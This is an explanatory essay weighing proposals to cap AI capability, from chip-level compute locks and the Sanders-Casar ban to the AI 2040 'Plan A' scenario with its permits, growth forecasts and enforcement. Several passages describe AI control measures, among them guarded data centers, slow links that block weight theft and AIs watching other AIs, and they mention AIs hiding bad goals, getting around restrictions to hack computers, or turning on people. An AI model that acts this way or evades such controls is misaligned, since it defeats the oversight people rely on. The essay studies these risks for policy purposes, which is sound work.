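Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (2025) sets out part of the plan in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The plan would bar AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning that it acts on its own, handles many kinds of task and does them as well as a capable person. AlphaFold would stay legal because it excels at one task and does nothing else. But an AI needs all three properties to replace an office worker, so the plan would also prevent a human-level AI workforce. People could still run many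 narrow systems, or many general ones that they closely supervised.

Aguirre would enforce the rule mainly through chips, because they are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy software. A chip could have a built-in lock that allows a licensed amount of computing before its owner has to ask for more. If a copy needs 3 million tokens to do a day's work, a license for 3 billion tokens a day would support 1,000 copies. Similar locks could limit how fast a model runs or how many chips can work together, so governments could use them to cap the number of copies and their speed as well as their ability.

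In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Despite the bill's title, the ban would cover human-level AI too, because the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office sets the threshold at systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty." The summary mentions no limit on the number of copies of weaker systems.

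In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and the United States would be acting alone. He is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, and has long wanted an AI agency.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues for a different kind of pause in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets from theft. He worries that a company might build a very powerful AI, see that it was dangerous and try to hold it back, only for China to steal it. It would then be very hard for the company to slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets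 him as wanting progress in alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, before the pause ends.

A pause on algorithms, taken literally, would not quite cap AI capability, because a company could still train a more capable model by using the same methods on more chips. Companies could also run as many copies of their present models as they could afford. By Li's estimate of capacity growth, the number of copies could still rise about 4.6-fold a year.

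Amodei (2026) rejects a ceiling on AI capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a stop or pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that pacing would bar a company from training or releasing a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. The capability limit would therefore rise as safety improved, and companies could run any number of copies of models below it.

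| Proposal | What it would limit | Human-level copies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | AI that is autonomous, general and intelligent | None as independent workers |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds human performance | None |
| Christiano | New algorithms, until companies can protect their models | Any number that existing methods can produce |
| Amodei | How quickly more capable models appear | Any number |

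None of the four would allow human-level copies to multiply while forbidding more capable AI, as a capability ceiling at the top-expert level is meant to do. The first two forbid the copies, and the last two would at most delay more capable AI.

### Why "human-level" is not one point

A human-level ceiling is hard to define because AI's abilities are very uneven. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions such as the Riemann hypothesis, but can't do the job of his video editor. Hardly any mathematician could solve these problems, while many thousands of people edit video for a living.

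Patel thinks today's AI is still worse than people at almost everything. It matches or surpasses them where there are good automatic measures of success, because developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. For example, a computer can check a proof, but nobody has written a program that can tell whether a joke in a video comes slightly too late.

Suppose regulators test a system on ten abilities. It is better than any person at four of them, about as good as a competent worker at three, and worse at the other three. Whether it is above the human level depends entirely on how they combine the scores:

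- If one superhuman ability is enough for a ban, the system is illegal, and so is every good chess program.
- If a system must be superhuman at everything, this one is legal. It would stay legal until its weakest ability passed the best people, by which time the other nine might be far beyond them.
- If the average decides, a system could design weapons better than any expert and still pass because it was hopeless at editing video.

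The second rule is closest to what people usually mean by stopping at the human level, but the example shows its weakness. AI could become qualitatively superintelligent in mathematics or computer security while still below the human level in much ordinary work. There may never be a system that matches top experts in every field without surpassing them in any.

Unevenness could also let regulators cap only the most dangerous abilities and leave the rest alone. The Sanders–Casar bill does something like this. It bans any system with a "precursor" trait, which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six traits it lists is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

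The magazine Reason objects that such systems already exist. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that current models could automate research to build smarter AI and that models could get around restrictions to hack into computers, both traits on the list. By their own description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Reason also complains that the penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, without defining it.

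This objection is convincing as a reading of the bill, but it doesn't show that limiting particular traits would fail. Sanders and Casar might reply that the most advanced models are already too dangerous. Their new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by making it less capable. But dangerous abilities also have ordinary uses. A model needs much the same skill to find a security flaw in its owner's software as in someone else's, and writing code to train a new AI is not very different from writing code to forecast the weather.

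A treaty could also set a limit without comparing models to people. Parekh mentions a capability measure that OpenAI bases on perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Perplexity is a single number that generally falls as models improve, so a treaty could forbid any model that scored below an agreed value. But later training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and a company can get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer. A model that met the limit could therefore become more dangerous without its score changing.

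### Could human-level copies build something better?

Even a well-defined ceiling on AI ability could fail, because the copies below it might do AI research. People built today's AI, so human-level researchers can evidently improve it, and a company whose AI is capped at the level of top experts could have millions of such researchers.

The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and these do more research. Working against this, each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Which effect wins depends on a number called r:

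r = how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles

The loop speeds up if r is greater than 1, keeps a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is less than 1. In terms of the research equation, r is λ/(1−φ) for AI software. If twice as many copies do twice as much research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The next table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months:

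| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's central estimate of r is slightly above 1. They based it on past software progress in fields such as image recognition, and it is uncertain enough that r could easily be below 1.

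A limit on ability would not by itself stop this loop. Developers could use every gain in efficiency to run more copies instead of better ones. In the table's third row, a million copies would become a billion in about three years without any new chips. Those copies could do more research, and most of what they learned would also help anyone who decided to break the limit.

A shortage of chips might stop the loop, because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running copies. Researchers usually test a new idea by training a small model with it. If the available chips can run only 100 such tests a week, a million more researchers could choose the tests more carefully but couldn't run more of them.

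Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Under the simpler of their two methods, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. But under the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the two were complements, so extra researchers would add very little without extra chips.

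The choice between these methods depends on whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. If it usually does, copies could run many tests on small models, but otherwise testing each important idea would take up a large part of the company's chips. A few years of records from four companies are limited evidence on this question.

A ceiling could also fail without an explosion. If r were 0.7 and chips were the bottleneck, progress would be slower, but AI would still eventually pass the human level because companies keep buying chips. The size of r mostly determines how much time governments would have to notice that a ceiling was failing.

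### How much AI research can AI do now?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

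Researchers chose to give these tasks to agents, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample. Research projects also consist of many such tasks. If a project needed ten in a row and the agents had a 46% chance at each, they would finish it unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. At 90% per task, they would finish it about a third of the time. Further progress of the kind OpenAI reports could therefore seem to make little difference to whole projects for a while and then make a very large one.

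The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a company leader, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu's remark is more recent than the October report, but it is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

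The speed-up is easier to see at Anthropic. METR, which has been assessing the company from outside, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Constantin writes that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

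Writing code has sped up far more than overall progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now produce on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not always mean more useful work, but the gap is what we would expect from Amdahl's law. If coding made up about 57% of the work and became eight times as fast while nothing else changed, the whole process would become only twice as fast.

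No company has yet developed AI that can build its own successors without human help. Amodei said at the end of November that models could not do this but might be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Patel expects AI research to be automated before many easier jobs because progress in it is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can check how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a video game it has never played. They could also train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. Cindy Wu objected in reply that most of the difficulty in building general AI is finding measures a model can't game.

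Patel replies that advances made for one purpose tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. He also cites a study he supported, in which the student Jerry Han compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

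This only partly answers Wu, since filtering text well is much easier to measure than good judgment in a long project. But if Patel is right, a ceiling that applied only to systems that match people at everything would miss the most important case. It would allow an AI that was excellent at AI research but useless at editing video, and copies of that AI could build a system that was good at both. Patel thinks such AIs could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year.

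### How soon could it happen?

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the strong version of such an explosion as about ten years of progress in six months, on a fixed pool of chips and with little new data from the real world. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

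Erdil's main reason is that there is too little evidence to be very confident in a feedback loop that continues through many doublings. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree, which supports him. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is close to full automation, and that this is slightly more likely than not to arrive in 2027. He then expects today's weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data models need to learn a skill, to disappear fairly quickly as research speeds up. That is plausible, but it assumes that the automated researchers can fix their own weaknesses.

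Other recent estimates are closer to Kokotajlo's. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, and Patel expects it by 2030. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a realistic plan either way.

Even Erdil's estimate, a 10% to 20% chance within three years, is high for a government considering a ceiling. Laws and treaties often take years to negotiate, so the government couldn't safely wait to see who was right. If Erdil is right, however, a government that acts early has a good chance of still being in time, and it could start with a moderate rule and tighten it later.

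### Limiting what the copies work on

A ceiling at the top-expert level would have to restrict what copies work on as well as how capable they are. Otherwise, it would allow a nearly unlimited supply of the researchers most likely to find a way past it. A lower ceiling would not reliably solve this problem, because a system that was ordinary at most work might still be an expert at AI research.

Amodei's speed limit, a mild restriction of this kind, would require a company to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The Straits Times reports that he recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment it may extend. According to Parekh, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

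A mandatory wait sets a minimum time between generations of models, however fast the copies think. If each generation could start only after the previous one's wait ended, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule would cause little delay today, when a generation takes months anyway, but it would matter much more if AI shortened that time to weeks. Its major weakness is that any number of older models could continue doing research during the wait.

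Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

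Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict recursive self-improvement until people have better control of it. If this became a ban on using copies for AI research, it would close the gap left by waiting periods. But lawmakers would have to decide what counts as AI research. A company that makes its customer-service copies cheaper may find methods that also make a larger model more capable. Safety research raises the same problem, since understanding how a model works can help people improve it.

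The strictest option would be to ban all research that makes AI more efficient. A ban would be easier to enforce than a rule that depended on researchers' intentions, but it would also slow the growth in numbers that a ceiling is supposed to allow. After three years there would be about 100 times as many copies as at the start, instead of the 2,700 times or more possible if prices fell as they do for older abilities. A government might accept that loss, since 100 times as many copies is still a very large workforce.

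Inspectors would have an advantage over anyone policing human scientists, because a copy thinks on its owner's chips and the owner can record every token it produces. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do, and they could use AI to help check these records. They would have to be thorough, because if 1% of 100 million copies secretly worked on better AI, that would be a million researchers, presumably many more than all the leading companies employ.

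Limits could also apply to training, because even a brilliant design is harmless until someone trains a model with it. But growth in the number of copies makes it easier to cheat on such a limit, since most chips that run copies can also train models. On Karnofsky's figures, the chips that run 300 million copies could complete a training run of 10^30 operations in a year. If the chip stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, all the chips together could complete the same run in about 34 days two years later. A government that broke an agreement might finish training before anyone agreed on how to respond.

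Aguirre's locks on connections between chips could help with this. Ordinary copies can run on small groups of chips, while companies now train their largest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A lock that let each chip communicate with only a few hundred others would leave most copies unaffected but make such a training run much harder. The lock would be less effective against later stages of training, in which copies mostly practice tasks separately and share only what they learn. Cheats could also try to train over slower connections, and under a ceiling they might have many expert copies to help them.

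## What would a world that stopped at top-expert AI look like?

The most detailed description of such a world is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China cap AI's capabilities at the level of top human experts for about five years, while the number of copies keeps growing. The six authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, recommend this policy but do not expect governments to adopt it. The effects described in the scenario, including its figures for growth and jobs, are the AI Futures Project's predictions of what would happen if governments carried out the plan fairly well.

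### Why stop at top experts?

In the scenario, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's data centers and make AI companies publish their research. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) says that companies start building more capable models again in January 2030. They work under a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate until about 2035. In 2040, when governments are convinced that AIs are trustworthy, they give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

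Kokotajlo calls the level at which progress pauses "top-expert-dominating AI," meaning AI that is at least as good as the best human expert in nearly every field. Because AI's abilities are uneven, the scenario's ceiling may be somewhat above top-expert level and could allow, for example, superhuman ability in mathematics.

The scenario stops at this level because its writers think it is close to the most capable AI that people could still control. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that the AIs would run in guarded data centers with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Safety would therefore not depend mainly on the AIs having good goals. Alexander does not expect these precautions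 to work against a superintelligence.

A lower ceiling would make control easier, but the AIs would be less useful for safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could work out how to align a superintelligence in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy human-level AIs, each thinking at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years. He doesn't expect them to do it in months, because an AI might hide bad goals, and tests would not quickly show whether a safety method had worked.

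Alexander also gives reasons not to wait many decades. Arms control treaties tend to break down eventually. The authors think inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, but a secret project using the rest might produce an intelligence explosion after more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let a university train a dangerous model. However, the plan allows the pause to continue if alignment is still unsolved in 2040.

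The plan also restricts what copies may work on. Regulators ban dangerous research methods, and the AIs that the public can use are deliberately bad at AI research.

### How could output grow by 85% a year?

Rodriguez and Cox put the scenario's growth rate at about 85% a year by 2032–33, which would double the economy in less than 14 months. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, puts US growth at just over 80% a year from 2033 through 2039. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quotes below the AI Futures Project's announcement. These figures are consistent if world output grows by about 45% a year from 2030 through 2032 and about 82% a year after that.

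In the scenario, AI takes over office work, AI-controlled robots take over physical work, and together they build more robots, chips and power stations. The speed of growth depends on how quickly this system can reproduce itself.

The loop would have to be very productive. If people invest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, as in the earlier example, 85% growth is possible only if a fully equipped AI worker producing $100,000 a year costs about $28,000. If people invested half of output, the worker could cost about $56,000, still far less than the $350,000 of capital used to produce the same output today.

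Automation would probably not be enough to reach the scenario's growth rate without much better production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* estimates that if robots and AIs replaced all human workers but every industry kept its present techniques, energy production would double in about four years, then again in about two. If the rest of the economy also doubled every two years, annual growth would be 41%, about half the scenario's rate.

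Its most sensitive assumption is that AI and robots can run the whole supply chain for robots and chips. If they can, Larsen argues in the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, very fast growth follows from any reasonable model. The next table uses the standard production equation to show what happens if robots and AIs account for only part of production, and everything else stays the same:

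| Share of production from robots and AIs | Growth if their number doubles each year | Growth if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 225% |
| 50% | 41% | 100% |
| 25% | 19% | 41% |

With a share of 85% and one doubling a year, growth is close to the scenario's figure. If the share were only half, growth would be half as fast. It would be even slower if nothing could replace the remaining inputs, because a single stage of chipmaking that still needed skilled people could slow the whole loop.

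Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reads the scenario as predicting 50% growth in 2032 and finds even that implausible. He thinks its model moves far too quickly from AIs that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and properly integrated into organizations. Some economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues had similar doubts, because power plants and robot factories take years to build. The authors reply to Krier that they have argued for fast adoption in detail and that he does not address their reasons. But their reply still depends on robots becoming good enough, and factories being able to make them, within a few years.

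The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* guesses that the economy would grow 30% to 60% a year, even though he expects weaker restrictions than the plan calls for. Over seven years, that would make the economy 6 to 27 times as large, compared with more than 60 times in the scenario. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses, also calls the forecasts too optimistic but argues that the plan would still make sense with much less growth.

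In the scenario, growth reaches its full speed about two years before AI reaches the level of top experts, and it doesn't slow down when AI stops improving. Limits on robots and chips hold growth back, rather than limits on AI capability. The scenario is a detailed example of how an economy could grow explosively under a capability ceiling, but it isn't independent evidence that one would, because it assumes that AI no better than top experts can automate nearly all work. It also can't show how much superintelligence would add to growth, because the limits on production apparently end at about the same time as the capability ceiling.

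Kokotajlo thinks the level at which AI stops improving matters. He expects that AI frozen at its mid-2026 abilities would, over 20 years, transform the world about as much as the internet did.

### Permits for robots and chips

The governments in the scenario limit growth with tradable permits, similar to those some countries use for carbon emissions. A regulator decides how many permits to issue, and companies buy and sell them, so the permits go to whoever will pay most. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar permits for risky training runs, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer. The permits in *AI 2040* cover robots and chips in general, so they limit the size of the whole AI economy.

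One purpose is to prevent an economic arms race. Alexander points out that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. For similar reasons, the countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that they can all monitor.

Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling of the economy a year. In a passage that *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, the countries limit growth in robot and chip production to fourfold a year. Both figures may be right, because output can grow more slowly than the number of machines. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes figures for the stock of AI chips, which grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. During the pause, the AI population still doubles once or twice a year.

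In 2032 the US limit is 80 million robots, about one for every two American workers today, and chips equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100s. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000. That price implies that companies would build many more robots if they could, so the limit must prevent a lot of growth. All 80 million permits together would be worth $16 trillion, about half of current US output.

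The government pays most of the permit fees to citizens as a dividend. Webull, which quotes the scenario, puts the dividend at $45,000 per adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The first payment would cost $12 trillion for about 270 million adults, and the robot permits could cover it if companies bought them all that year. Alexander gives different figures, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, and notes that they are adjusted for a steep fall in prices.

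By either account, the dividend grows much faster than the economy. Webull's figures rise 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while output growing 85% a year would rise only about sixfold. Unless the price adjustment explains the difference, the government would have to collect a rapidly growing share of national output through permits.

Countries would also have to agree on how to divide the permits. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this to be the hardest part of the negotiations. An equal number of robots per person would reduce China's current lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had.

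By 2036–37, only about 8% of Americans have jobs, compared with about half now. Kokotajlo expects people to feel incredibly wealthy, because AIs and robots produce almost everything cheaply and have built new housing for anyone who wants it. He is much less certain about the social effects, but he expects existing political factions to break up and new ideologies to replace many old ones. These changes would be fast by present standards, but people would still think at their usual speed, so society could not change nearly as fast as the AIs can think.

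### What if the deal breaks down?

Even if governments adopt the plan, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The authors put the chance that governments adopt this plan or something like it at 5% to 20%. Combining these estimates gives a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and catastrophe is avoided. Kokotajlo still recommends the plan because he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

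The 15% covers the whole plan, including the superintelligence at the end, so it is not an estimate of how dangerous large numbers of top-expert AIs would be if the pause never ended.

A collapse of the agreement could be especially dangerous because chips accumulate during the pause. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. He uses the authors' estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

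Larsen now estimates that a tenfold change has a sixfold effect, with an 80% chance that the effect is between 3.5-fold and 8-fold. Even at 3.5, the year would shrink to a month in 2033 and about two and a half days in 2040. An estimate for a tenfold change may not hold for a 10,000-fold one, especially as some experiments may take a minimum amount of time. But if extra chips speed up AI research at all, the growth in chips that allows more copies would also make a broken agreement more dangerous.

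One proposal would enforce the agreement by letting the United States and China destroy each other's computing power. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. Chinese data centers would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If either country broke the agreement, both could lose their data centers and return to roughly where they were before it.

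Davidson doubts that this threat would work. Detecting cheating might take several days, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. If the United States cheated, China would have to decide whether to destroy American data centers, knowing it would lose its own. To prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy the robots and chip factories, which by then would be most of the physical economy. A government unsure how dangerous superintelligence was might choose to race instead.

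*Plan A by AI 2040* argues that knowledge of how to make AI safe would also accumulate during the pause, so a later explosion might be safer despite being faster. This is reasonable, but the knowledge would help only if whoever broke the agreement took the time to use it. Davidson would start by limiting chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, since a government can add chips later more easily than it can persuade anyone to destroy them. Larsen says this approach deserves study and might be easier to enforce. Limiting chips would also mean far fewer copies and probably much less growth.

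*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators don't, and the US president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. Kokotajlo replied that even this would be better than the present situation and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

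Another objection in the critique is that China might not want the deal, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and ahead in many other industries. Kokotajlo accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thinks the United States would then have more reason to.

### Who would hold power?

Some critics find the scenario's society bleak even if the deal holds. Almost everyone would depend on government payments, and Kulveit and colleagues' warning about states that no longer need their citizens' work would apply directly. To reduce this danger, the scenario has AI spread among many companies and countries and its training made public. Citizens would know more about the AIs running the economy, but they would still need a government willing to keep paying the dividend.

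Surveillance is another concern. To verify the agreement, governments would install taps in data centers, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that they could use these to read almost everything people do with AI. The plan limits fully private AI use to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about one-millionth of the 100 billion it allows for AI use without a guarantee of full privacy. If people used AI to run businesses and political campaigns, such surveillance would give governments extraordinary power.

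Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He adds that the plan could still work with a much larger private share. This weakens the objection to the plan's design, but governments might not choose the more private version. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the simpler fear that people would need a license for a laptop. The rules would mainly cover specialized chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000.

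Krier's broader objection is that the plan gives governments too much power over research and technology. The authors reply that governments can already interfere with AI companies in many ways, and that tradable permits leave most decisions to the market. Larsen still accepts that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which would be a disadvantage if they used that power badly.

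### Too much restraint, or too little?

Nate Soares, who favors a full halt, calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects that people and AIs working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers, and that people would continue toward superintelligence anyway. He thinks the plan might still do some good by producing evidence that persuades governments to stop altogether.

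*Plan A by AI 2040* calls a long halt "Plan S." It is sympathetic to the idea but considers governments less likely to agree to it or maintain it, partly because people would receive much less of AI's wealth during the halt. It adds that even slowing AI research tenfold would probably require intrusive surveillance, since the line between forbidden and ordinary research is unclear.

Maxwell Tabarrok objects that safety has improved along with capability, and that researchers would have learned little about the models of 2026 from a pause in 2023. Larsen answers that under the plan, companies would continue quickly to top-expert AI, which researchers could then study, rather than pause at today's level. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers."

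Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, traces much of the disagreement to different expectations about AI. He thinks the plan would require large sacrifices for little benefit if superintelligence isn't coming by 2040. If it will otherwise arrive around 2030, he thinks the plan is naive but the alternatives are more naive. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts they would keep such an agreement, because AI has already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.
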